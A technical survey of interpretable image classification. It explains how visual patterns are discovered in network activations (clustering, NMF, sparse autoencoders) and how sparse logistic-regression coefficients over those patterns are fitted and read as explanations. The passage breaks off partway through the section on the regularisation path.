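# Explaining Image Classifiers with Logistic-Regression Coefficients over Learned Visual Patterns

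## Image classifiers, visual patterns and the case for reading coefficients

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which turn pixels into a decision through a long chain of additions and multiplications. The constants in that chain, called weights, are learned from example images, and a large network has billions of them. Reading the weights does not help a radiologist or a birdwatcher understand why a particular picture got a particular label.

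Some explanation methods keep most of an image classifier's computation unchanged but restructure the last step as a weighted sum of scores for visual patterns, such as stripes, a beak or a glossy surface. They present the weights as the explanation.

### Backbone, head and logits

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a deep network as two parts joined end to end. The backbone is by far the larger part. It turns an image into a list of numbers, the activations; ResNet-50, a widely used network, produces 2,048 of them. The linear head is the final layer. For each class it multiplies every activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which gives one number per class, the logit:

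$$\ell_k = b_k + \sum_{i=1}^{D} v_{ki}\,a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th of $D$ activations, $v_{ki}$ is the weight the head gives it for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a head on ResNet-50 holds about two million weights.

A weighted sum can be a strong classifier if the activations are good, because the backbone that produces them has already done most of the difficult visual processing. In *DINOv3* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a backbone on unlabeled images, froze it, and fitted only a linear head on top. That head classified 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images correctly.

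Statisticians used this kind of head long before neural networks, under the name logistic regression. With two classes, say "zebra" and "not zebra", a single logit is enough, and the logistic function converts it to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}$$

A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88%, and a logit of −2 gives 12%. Adding 1 to the logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With many classes, the softmax function does the same job for all the logits together:

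$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to give the correct classes high probability by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct class. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) uses a weighted version of this loss to train one linear layer from $D$ activations to 1,000 classes on top of a frozen backbone. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit is also the most probable. An explanation can therefore work with logits, where contributions add.

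### A layer of patterns in between

The trouble with the two million weights is partly their number and partly what they attach to. Activation 512 seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. The remedy is to insert a layer between backbone and head that converts activations into pattern scores, each saying how strongly one recurring visual feature is present. Some methods take the patterns from human annotations, and others find them by algorithm. The head then becomes

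$$\ell_k = b_k + \sum_{j} w_{kj}\,s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the score of pattern $j$ and $w_{kj}$ is its coefficient for class $k$. The product $w_{kj}s_j$ is the pattern's contribution to the logit for one image. An explanation of a single photograph might look like this, with invented numbers and only two classes, "zebra" and "not zebra":

| Pattern | Coefficient for "zebra" | Score in this photo | Contribution |
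|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white stripes | +3.0 | 0.9 | +2.7 |
| Hooves | +1.2 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Dry grass | +0.5 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Orange fur | −2.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Bias | | | −1.5 |
| Logit | | | +2.0 |

The logit of 2.0 means a probability of 88%. The coefficients are the same for every photograph, while the scores and contributions vary. The table also shows that the background affects the prediction, which a user may not like. With a grass score of zero, the logit would be 1.6 and the probability 83%. Current work still breaks down predictions this way. For example, *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) splits each class score into signed concept contributions plus a class bias.

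Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its usual name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, though they point to versions from 2009 for faces and animals. They write the classifier as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ predicts a set of concepts that people specified in advance and $f$ predicts the class from those concepts alone. Their bird classifier used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. Its $f$ was a logistic regression, and the best version misclassified 19.9% of test birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network of matching design. A second classifier graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts and slightly outperformed its ordinary counterpart, but its $f$ was a small three-layer network. Users of any concept bottleneck can therefore overwrite a concept score ("no bone spur here") and see how the prediction changes, but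 they will not always have coefficients to read.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent formal set-up in which the last part of the model is usually simple and often linear, with most coefficients at zero. It also covers models that discover patterns first and name them afterwards, which avoids the cost of expert annotation.

*Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) gives a small, clear example of the method, using about 1,500 photographs of monument façades in four architectural styles. One network marks which of 15 architectural elements appear in a photograph, and a logistic regression predicts the style from those binary labels. Pointed, ogee and trefoil arches have positive coefficients only for Gothic. The explanation is a template sentence that gives the predicted style, the elements present that led to it, and their weights. The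 combined system reached 94.0% accuracy, against 96.5% for the best opaque network in the comparison.

### A probe's weights and a head's weights

Linear models have two uses in this field, and the literature describes both in similar terms. One is the linear probe, which tests whether activations carry some piece of information. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known example, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To study stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things (30 were enough in some of the paper's experiments) and a set of random photographs. The analyst then runs both sets through a trained network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier's weights, one per activation, form a vector at right angles to the boundary between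 the sets.

That vector is a direction in activation space, the direction of "more striped". Its individual entries are no more readable than the activations they multiply, and nothing about zebras has gone into it. TCAV needs a further step to connect the two. It computes how fast the zebra logit changes when the activations move a little way along the stripe direction:

$$S = \nabla \ell_{\text{zebra}} \cdot d_{\text{stripes}}$$

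The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. Even a set of random images would yield some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ consistently from one half.

A head over pattern scores predicts classes, using one coefficient for each pattern and class. People present these coefficients directly as importances. Kim and colleagues note that in logistic regression, "coefficient weights are often interpreted as the importance of each feature". In the zebra table, a probe could supply the stripe score of 0.9, while the head supplies the coefficient of +3.0.

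Confusing the two leads people to take a successful probe as proof that the network uses the concept. Koh and colleagues warn that even if some combination of activations predicts a narrowed knee joint well, it is hard to test whether that information affects the network's grade. Probes can also be inaccurate. On an ordinary bird network, their probes got about 9% of attributes wrong, compared with 3% for a network trained on the attributes.

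### Which classifier the coefficients belong to

Coefficients describe the model they sit in, which may or may not be the one a user cares about. There are three arrangements.

In a replacement, the developer discards the old head, keeps the backbone, and trains a new head on the true labels. Wong and colleagues do this with the backbone's activations instead of discovered patterns, and their new head uses only 20 to 30 activations per ImageNet class. The new coefficients show exactly how the new classifier combines its inputs, but they explain the old classifier only if the two work alike.

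A surrogate is a model trained to reproduce the original network's outputs rather than the true labels, while the network stays in use. LIME, a popular surrogate method, makes many altered copies of one image, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original image. Bennetot and colleagues object that such an explanation describes the surrogate rather than the network. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use the more neutral term "explanation by simplification" for building a simpler system that resembles the original.

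The last arrangement rewrites the network's own head and needs no new fit to labels or outputs. Suppose an algorithm has found pattern directions $d_j$ such that the activations are roughly a sum of them, $a \approx \sum_j s_j d_j$. Substituting this into the head gives

$$v_k \cdot a \;\approx\; \sum_j (v_k \cdot d_j)\, s_j$$

so the coefficient of pattern $j$ for class $k$ is $v_k \cdot d_j$, the overlap between the head's weights and the pattern's direction. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) applies this to a logistic regression on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and lists the seven patterns with the largest overlaps. The only error is the part of the activations that the patterns fail to rebuild. The formula also ties the probe to the head. When nothing but a linear head follows the layer in question, TCAV's sensitivity $S$ is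 this same overlap, and it is identical for every image.

Actual systems mix the arrangements. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large pool of patterns and a black-box "teacher" classifier on the same frozen backbone. It adds patterns one at a time, choosing each for how well it accounts for what the current selection misses in the teacher's outputs. But it trains the final head on the true labels, so the coefficients belong to a replacement for the teacher, even though the patterns were chosen to imitate it.

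### What "transparent" means here

Advocates of linear heads call them transparent. The standard three-part definition of transparency comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016).

- **Simulatability:** a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning by itself.
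- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it settles on a unique solution.

Later authors changed the last part. For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, it concerns whether a user can follow the process from input to output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses similar wording. This matters for coefficients because a user can follow a finished weighted sum even if a slightly different training set would have produced quite different weights.

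Whether a linear head is simulatable depends on its size. Lipton argues that linear models are not inherently interpretable, since one with enough inputs can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Wong and colleagues tested this by showing online workers visualisations of five activations, with their coefficients, for an unnamed class. They then asked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. The workers chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse head and 35.6% with the ordinary dense head, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

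Decomposability is harder to achieve because it depends on the inputs. Bennetot and colleagues judge their logistic regression transparent in all three respects, but concede that their system does not explain why it detects an arch. Lipton adds that a weight's sign can depend on the other inputs. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

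### The case in four premises

The familiar alternative is a saliency heatmap, which is laid over a single image to mark the regions credited with the prediction. It is often computed from how much the logit changes when each pixel changes slightly. The heatmap shows where the evidence is, but viewers have to work out what the evidence is, and they may disagree about whether a bright patch on a rabbit marks its head or the colour of its muzzle.

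A list of coefficients shows which visual patterns serve as evidence for a whole class. Wong and colleagues hoped for "the best of both worlds", the accuracy of learned features and the readability of a linear model. The largest coefficients give the reasons behind a classifier's decisions only if four conditions hold.

1. **A few patterns carry the decision.** If hundreds of small contributions settle the matter, a list of the top five is a selection from the reasons and may be a misleading one.
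2. **A coefficient measures importance.** The weight has to reflect how much the pattern matters to the output, despite differences in how the scores are scaled, how often each pattern occurs, and which other patterns are in the model.
3. **Each pattern means what its label says.** Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, caution that learned concepts may not match the meanings people give them. Good accuracy does not rule this out: Alshami and colleagues found models that predicted both concepts and classes well while their concept scores rested on the wrong parts of the image or carried extra information about the class, a fault known as leakage.
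4. **The linear model is, or reproduces, the classifier being explained.** A replacement head meets this condition if the replacement is the classifier in use. A surrogate has to earn it by matching the original network's behaviour, and a rewritten head meets it as far as the patterns rebuild the activations.

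## How visual patterns are discovered and scored

Pattern discovery starts from a table of activations, $A$. Each row belongs to one image, or to one crop or position within an image, and each column to one of the backbone's outputs. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main discovery methods all approximate this table as the product of two others:

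$$A \approx U V^\top$$

$V$ is the dictionary, with one column for each pattern direction $d_j$. $U$ holds the pattern scores, with one row for each row of $A$. (The capital $V$ is the field's usual notation and is unrelated to the head weights $v_k$.) Each row of this equation is the sum $a \approx \sum_j s_j d_j$, the same sum used to rewrite a network's own head.

The algorithm picks $U$ and $V$ to minimise the reconstruction error, which is the sum of squared differences between $A$ and the product:

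$$\min_{U,V}\ \lVert A - UV^\top \rVert_F^2$$

Statisticians call this dictionary learning. Infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, because for any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $U$ with $UM$ and $V$ with $V(M^{-1})^\top$ leaves the product unchanged. Each method therefore adds a constraint, which determines what counts as a pattern.

### Clusters, components and parts

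K-means clustering has the tightest constraint. Each row of $U$ contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every item belongs to exactly one pattern, and each pattern is the average of a cluster of activations.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a method for finding visual patterns and scoring their importance. ACE takes about 50 images of one class and divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so the segments range from textures to whole objects. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, records the activations at a late layer, clusters them, and discards segments far from their cluster's centre. TCAV then rates each cluster's importance for the class. For "basketball", the most important pattern was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found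 a jersey in 48 of them.

People found ACE's patterns coherent. Thirty participants had to spot the odd one out among six images, and they succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's patterns and 97% with hand-labelled ones. They agreed less about what the patterns were. On average, 56% of them described a pattern with the word most often chosen for it or a synonym.

K-means assigns each segment to only one pattern, with a score of yes or no. A segment showing striped fur against grass therefore has to count as either striped fur or grass. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) raises a different problem with ACE, which fills the area around each segment with a blank value that may itself alter the activations.

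Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't constrain the scores and requires only that the pattern directions be at right angles to each other. A classical theorem guarantees that no other dictionary of the same size reconstructs the activations better. But nearly every score is non-zero, and scores can be negative, so describing an image means adding and subtracting many patterns. PCA also favors patterns that vary across images. If every dog photograph shows a dog's head, the head hardly varies across the class, and PCA may miss it.

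Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of $U$ and $V$ to be zero or positive. This suits the many backbones that set negative activations to zero. Since no pattern can cancel another, the patterns have to add up to the whole and so tend to resemble parts of it.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) applies NMF to the backbone's last feature map, a coarse grid with a list of activations at each position. The method, ICE, treats the activations at each position in every image of a class as a row of $A$. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the resulting patterns. They showed 157 online participants an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five patterns it belonged to, so guessing would give 20%. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet,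 participants were right 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with k-means and 38% with PCA. NMF clearly beat PCA in all three set-ups tested, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant in only one, so reconstruction is a stronger reason than readability to choose NMF over clustering.

CRAFT also uses NMF, but on square crops, which need no filling. It selects images by the class the network predicts rather than their true label, because the aim is to understand the network, including its mistakes. For example, when a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", CRAFT traced the error to two patterns that are common in pictures of people shovelling, one of dirt and one resembling ski pants.

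CRAFT also addresses the choice of layer. Fel and colleagues found in 2023 that the last layer generally scored best on measures of dictionary quality. It also has the simplest link to the class, since only the linear head follows it. But a network trained to separate classes gradually merges everything that belongs to one class, so late patterns can be blends that nobody can name. When that happens, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest for the pattern and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which splits the pattern into sub-patterns.

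### The 2023 comparison

The same 2023 paper compared PCA, k-means and NMF on ten ImageNet classes. Lower is better for reconstruction error and instability.

| Measure | Network | PCA | NMF | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Reconstruction error | ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Reconstruction error | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
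| Share of scores equal to zero | EfficientNetV2 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Share of scores equal to zero | ResNet-50 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Share of scores equal to zero | MobileNetV2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Instability | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Instability | ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Instability | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Fel and colleagues measured instability by repeating the extraction on different subsets of the images, pairing the most similar patterns, and recording how much the paired directions differed.

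No method could have come first on every measure, because for a given number of patterns PCA has the lowest possible reconstruction error and k-means has the fewest possible non-zero scores. An image that contains several patterns needs several non-zero scores to be reconstructed accurately, so improving one of these measures tends to worsen the other. K-means was more stable than PCA, probably because cluster centres sit where data are dense, and a new sample will be dense in much the same places. Many principal components explain similar amounts of variation, so a small change in the sample can rotate them into one another. NMF came second on all three measures, and Fel and colleagues recommended it as the compromise.

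The table is now mostly of historical interest, because it leaves out the method that has since become standard.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to compute the scores as well as the dictionary. In Rao, Mahajan and colleagues' *Discover-then-Name* (2024), it has this form:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^\top a), \qquad \hat a = W_D^\top s$$

The encoder weights $W_E$ turn activations into scores, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The decoder weights $W_D$ turn the scores back into an approximation $\hat a$ of the activations. The decoder weights attached to score $j$ form the pattern direction $d_j$. Training minimises

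$$L = \lVert \hat a - a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second adds up the scores. A larger $\lambda$ drives more scores to zero and makes the reconstruction worse. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest scores for each input.

PCA can find at most as many patterns as a layer has activations, whereas an autoencoder's dictionary is usually several times larger. The larger dictionary is useful because networks appear to store more features than they have activations, by letting features overlap. An autoencoder trains without labels on ordinary deep-learning software, so the method scales to millions of images.

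*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana et al., 2025) compared autoencoders with variants of NMF on four large vision models. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations better at equal sparsity but were much less stable. When the researchers retrained a TopK autoencoder on the same data with only the random seed changed, the best-matched patterns had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. The paper roughly interprets this as half the patterns surviving a rerun and half being new, although the same average could result if every pattern had shifted. In one example, the second most important pattern for "rabbit" had no counterpart in the next run.

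Changes in the dictionary make a head's coefficients harder to interpret, because the coefficients refer to the patterns in a particular dictionary. If a new random seed replaces half of those patterns, the listed reasons for "rabbit" change even though the backbone has not.

*Archetypal SAE* makes patterns more stable by requiring each one to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that sum to one. This prevents patterns from drifting into empty regions of activation space. The constraint raised stability to the level of the older methods, and a slightly relaxed version reconstructed activations as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

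Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the encoder. One multiplication per input is a fast guess at scores that would ideally come from solving a separate optimisation problem for each input:

$$\min_{s \ge 0}\ \tfrac12 \lVert a - V s \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1$$

(A constant offset is left out here.) This was tested on synthetic data whose true patterns and scores were known. For a standard autoencoder with about 3,000 patterns, keeping the dictionary fixed and solving for the scores properly raised the correlation with the true scores from 0.833 to 0.975. For a TopK autoencoder with about 12,000 patterns, the same procedure left the correlation near zero because the dictionary itself was wrong.

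ConSDL solves a separate optimisation problem for each input throughout training. It then re-estimates the non-zero scores without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and makes near-duplicate patterns less likely to be active together. Across two vision and two language models, it improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for patterns and 35.9% for scores, compared with the average of six autoencoder designs. In the synthetic tests, agreement between runs correlated with accuracy at 0.90 for patterns and 0.99 for scores, although two runs can agree and both be wrong. The main drawback is the computation needed to optimise for each input separately.

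### From a pattern to one number per image

A linear head takes one score per pattern per image, but a pattern can appear in several places. ICE computes a score at every position and averages them. Averaging is linear, so the overlap formula for rewriting a network's own head still holds. CRAFT averages the activations before scoring. For a new image, it keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the non-negative scores that best reconstruct the averaged activations.

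An average score depends on both how strongly a pattern appears and how much of the image it covers. On a 7 by 7 grid, a beak that fills two positions contributes 2/49 of its local strength to the score, while grass that fills half the image contributes about 1/2. A distinctive beak can therefore have a low score and a large coefficient that compensates for it.

Many systems avoid the problem by using CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images. One network encodes images and the other encodes text, and training brings each image close to its own caption in a shared space. CLIP gives a single list of activations for the whole image, so there are no positions left to combine. The simplest score is then the cosine similarity between the image and the pattern:

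$$s_j = \frac{a \cdot d_j}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

Here $d_j$ can be a discovered direction or the encoding of a phrase such as "striped fur".

Cosine similarity scores each pattern independently, so similar patterns can all score highly on the same evidence. Suppose two patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and an image consists of only the first. The cosine scores are 1.0 and 0.8, which suggests that both patterns are present. A sparse decomposition, which reconstructs the image from all the patterns jointly, gives 1.0 and 0. An autoencoder combines aspects of both approaches. Its encoder computes each score separately, as cosine similarity does, but uses weights learned so that the scores together reconstruct the image. Most of these scores are exactly zero for any one image, which keeps the list of contributions short.

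### One dictionary per class or one for all

ACE, ICE and CRAFT each build a separate dictionary for every class. The LENS Project, a website based partly on CRAFT, shows such dictionaries for a ResNet-50 and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each class has a page with its ten most important patterns, which for "espresso" include black coffee, foam, latte art and the handle of the cup. An importance of 30% means the pattern supplies 30% of the summed logits of the images the network assigns to that class.

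These lists allow comparisons within a class but not between classes. If the zebra and tiger dictionaries each contain a stripe pattern, the two patterns are different directions with different scores, and nothing fixes their relative scale. Doubling a direction's length halves its scores and doubles its coefficient without changing any prediction, so comparing the two coefficients cannot show whether stripes matter more for zebras or for tigers.

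Per-class dictionaries also tend to leave out evidence against a class. Orange fur counts against "zebra", but zebra photographs contain hardly any orange fur, so an algorithm run only on those photographs is unlikely to find the pattern.

A logistic regression that covers all classes needs the same inputs for each class, so the classes must share one dictionary of visual patterns. *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (2023) builds this dictionary by running ACE on each class separately, then clustering the resulting cluster centres from all classes together.

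Rao and colleagues use one dictionary across datasets. They trained an autoencoder on CLIP's activations for CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images, and froze it. They then fitted new linear heads for ImageNet, for photographs of places, and for two collections of small images. Every head uses the same stripe score, so within a head, the stripe coefficients for two classes multiply the same number. Coefficients for different patterns, such as stripes and hooves, are harder to compare because the patterns' scores can differ in scale and frequency.

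### How patterns get names

K-means, NMF and autoencoders return directions without labels. The basic way to label a direction is to look at the images that score highest on it and describe what they have in common, but this is slow for a dictionary with thousands of directions.

CLIP makes patterns quicker to name because text encodings and pattern directions are in the same space. Rao and colleagues encoded the 20,000 most frequent English words and gave each pattern the word whose encoding had the highest cosine similarity to the pattern's direction. The names include "turquoise", "striped", "fog", "sunglasses" and "asleep". The images with the highest scores for "asleep" show sleeping animals of different species, and the name also fitted in datasets not used for training.

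The procedure always returns a word, even when no word fits, so the similarity between the pattern and its name is worth checking. Rao and colleagues asked people to rate whether a pattern's top images shared any recognisable feature, using patterns with high, intermediate and low similarity to their names. Ratings fell as similarity fell. Low similarity can therefore mean that the vocabulary lacks the right word or that the pattern makes no sense to people.

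A multimodal language model can write longer descriptions. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, do this in a pipeline called PCBM-ReD:

1. An autoencoder finds patterns in CLIP's activations, and for each pattern the pipeline collects the images with the highest scores.
2. One model describes the visual features in each of these images. A second model condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts, such as "orange legs and feet".
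3. The second model grades the candidates. Only those that are visible, useful for the task and free of shortcuts such as backgrounds receive high grades, and the pipeline drops the rest.
4. A search adds concepts one at a time, choosing whichever one best improves the reconstruction of CLIP's image activations from the concepts' text encodings.
5. Each image becomes a sparse weighted sum of the selected text encodings. The weights are the concept scores, and a linear head predicts the class from the sum.

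On eleven datasets, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for an ordinary linear head on the same CLIP backbone. In a smaller comparison on three datasets with another CLIP backbone, it averaged 76.9%, compared with 74.5% for Discover-then-Name and 77.0% for the ordinary head.

Two features of this design weaken it as an explanation of the original classifier. First, the scores in step 5 measure similarity to a phrase, not to the direction the autoencoder discovered in step 1, so any mismatch between pattern and phrase carries over into the explanation. Second, the filter in step 3 is meant to remove background concepts, but if the original classifier recognises zebras partly by dry grass, an auditor would want to see that. High accuracy does not rule out either problem, because it depends on how well the phrases jointly rebuild the activations and not on whether each phrase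 is true of the image, so the names need separate tests. For example, one of the top published concepts for "Tibetan terrier" is a dark brown creature with black and white stripes.

The mechanistic concept bottleneck model of *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also starts from what a trained network has learned.

### Starting from a word list

In the older approach, experts first write down the concepts, as in Koh and colleagues' bird attributes, or a language model lists features for each class. The developer then trains or adapts the classifier to score them. Each concept's meaning is fixed before any scoring, which is an advantage for a hospital that wants explanations in terms of bone spurs and joint narrowing.

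The backbone may not be able to detect what is on the list. Gong and colleagues point out that lists written by language models include things photographs can't show, such as the taste of a food. Lists also leave things out. A person would probably not list jerseys among basketball's defining features, but ACE found that pattern without being given a list.

Gong and colleagues compared concepts from three sources using the same selection and scoring steps. Concepts from their discovery procedure gave higher accuracy than either concepts a language model had written from the class names or a general list of English concepts. Thirty-nine volunteers also rated explanations based on the discovered concepts higher than those based on the language model's list, both for naming visible features and for describing the image correctly. Part of the gain may come from the filtering step, since the volunteers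 rated an unfiltered version lower than the full one.

### Patterns learned together with the classifier

All the methods so far find patterns in a finished backbone. It is also possible to learn the patterns and the classifier at the same time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, do so with a system called BotCL. It holds a fixed number of learned vectors, one per pattern, and compares each with the features at every position in the image. The comparison gives an attention value $a_{jm}$ for pattern $j$ at position $m$, and the score is

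$$s_j = \tanh\Big(\sum_m a_{jm}\Big)$$

The tanh function keeps the score below 1, so the score soon levels off as a pattern covers more of the image. A linear head without a bias predicts the class from these scores alone.

Training for classification accuracy alone would not produce readable patterns, so BotCL adds terms to the training loss. One makes scores more similar for images from the same class and more different for images from different classes. Others encourage each pattern to look alike wherever it appears, different patterns to cover different things, and scores to be close to 0 or 1.

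With 50 patterns, BotCL classified 74.0% of test birds correctly, compared to 73.1% for an ordinary network with the same backbone. On the first 200 ImageNet classes, it reached 79.5%, compared to 78.6%. With more classes, it was less accurate than the ordinary network, and training tended to fail when the number of patterns was large.

On an artificial dataset, joint training made the patterns more useful for classification but less likely to cover a single shape each. Wang and colleagues generated images of random shapes, in which combinations of five shapes defined the classes and ten other shapes were distractions. With 15 patterns, BotCL reached 99.8% accuracy and k-means reached 74.7%. But BotCL's patterns often covered more than one shape. On a purity measure, where 1 means that each pattern covers a single shape, BotCL scored 0.74 and k-means scored 0.98.

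Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues pushed the scores harder towards 0 and 1. They suggest that the scores had been encoding information beyond a pattern's presence or absence, such as the area it occupies. This resembles leakage, and one of the loss terms may encourage it, since that term uses the class labels to shape the scores directly.

Part prototypes are an older form of joint learning. The best-known system, ProtoPNet, learns vectors that stand for small image parts, such as a bird's head, and scores each one by its closest match anywhere in the image. Using the closest match avoids the penalty that averaging imposes on small parts. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, ProtoPNet reached 72.5% on birds and 75.2% on the 200 ImageNet classes, slightly below BotCL, and needed far more patterns.

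### Patterns with more than one direction

Nearly all of these methods represent a pattern as a single direction, so the pattern can only be more or less present. Some visual features also vary in kind. Curves vary in orientation, for example, and an autoencoder needs a separate pattern for each range of orientations. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks that switch on or off as a whole. The norm of a block's scores, $\lVert z_g \rVert_2$, measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which version of the concept is present.

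In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, one block stayed active for curves of every orientation, whereas an ordinary autoencoder split them among many patterns. In Meta's DINOv3 backbone, one block tracked how much sunlight reached an object and another tracked cast shadow, regardless of the object. Dictionaries with blocks of two to four directions needed fewer bits to describe DINOv3's activations to a given accuracy than dictionaries of single directions did. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

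If concepts have several dimensions, it is hard to assign each pattern a single coefficient. A new head could use only the length $\lVert z_g \rVert_2$, which gives each block one coefficient but discards the position within the block. It could instead give each direction in the block its own coefficient, but the choice of directions is arbitrary because rotating them within the block changes the coefficients without changing the predictions.

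A rewritten head avoids the arbitrariness because the block's total contribution to a logit does not depend on the rotation. This contribution is $v_k \cdot m_g$, where $m_g$ is the part of the activations that the block supplies. It does depend on the position within the block, so a concept can be equally strong in two images but count for the class in one and against it in the other. We can still compute the contribution for each image, but no single number describes the block's effect on the class.

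## Fitting a sparse logistic regression over the patterns

A list of five patterns explains a decision only if those five account for most of it. The invented zebra table had four patterns, but a dictionary for ImageNet has thousands, and an ordinary logistic regression gives nearly every one a non-zero coefficient for every class. The usual remedy is to penalise coefficients during training so that most become exactly zero.

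### The elastic net

Training minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_i \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k,j}\Big(\alpha\,|w_{kj}| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,w_{kj}^2\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images, $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class of image $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty, called the elastic net, mixes the L1 and L2 penalties in proportions set by $\alpha$.

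The L1 part of the penalty, $|w_{kj}|$, makes some coefficients exactly zero. It grows at the same rate whether a coefficient increases from 0 to 0.1 or from 3 to 3.1, so a pattern gets a nonzero coefficient only if it reduces the cross-entropy faster than that fixed rate. The L2 part, $w_{kj}^2$, grows slowly near zero and quickly for large coefficients, so it shrinks coefficients without removing them. Wong and colleagues include the L2 part because it guarantees a unique solution and lets closely correlated inputs enter the model together, whereas L1 alone may keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. Most work in this field sets $\alpha$ to 0.99, which makes the penalty nearly all L1.

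The penalty acts on the size of each coefficient, which depends on the units of the score. A small part such as a beak has a low average score and needs a large coefficient, so an unadjusted penalty would tend to drop it and keep a large patch of grass. To prevent this, developers first standardise the scores by subtracting each pattern's mean over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. A coefficient then gives the change in the logit when the score rises by one standard deviation.

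Standardising also changes the meaning of zero, which now stands for an average amount of the pattern. An image without the pattern has a negative score, and multiplying that by a negative coefficient gives a positive contribution, so the absence of a pattern can count in favour of a class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* shows an example from a competing system in which the four largest contributions for a photograph of a great grey shrike all came from things the bird lacked, including "red shoulders" and "large black spider".

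### The path from empty to dense

No formula gives the right value of $\lambda$, so the solver fits the model for a whole series of values, called the regularisation path. It starts at the smallest penalty that keeps every coefficient at zero:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \max_{j,k}\ \frac{1}{N\alpha}\,\Big|\sum_{i} s_{ij}\,y_{ik}\Big|$$

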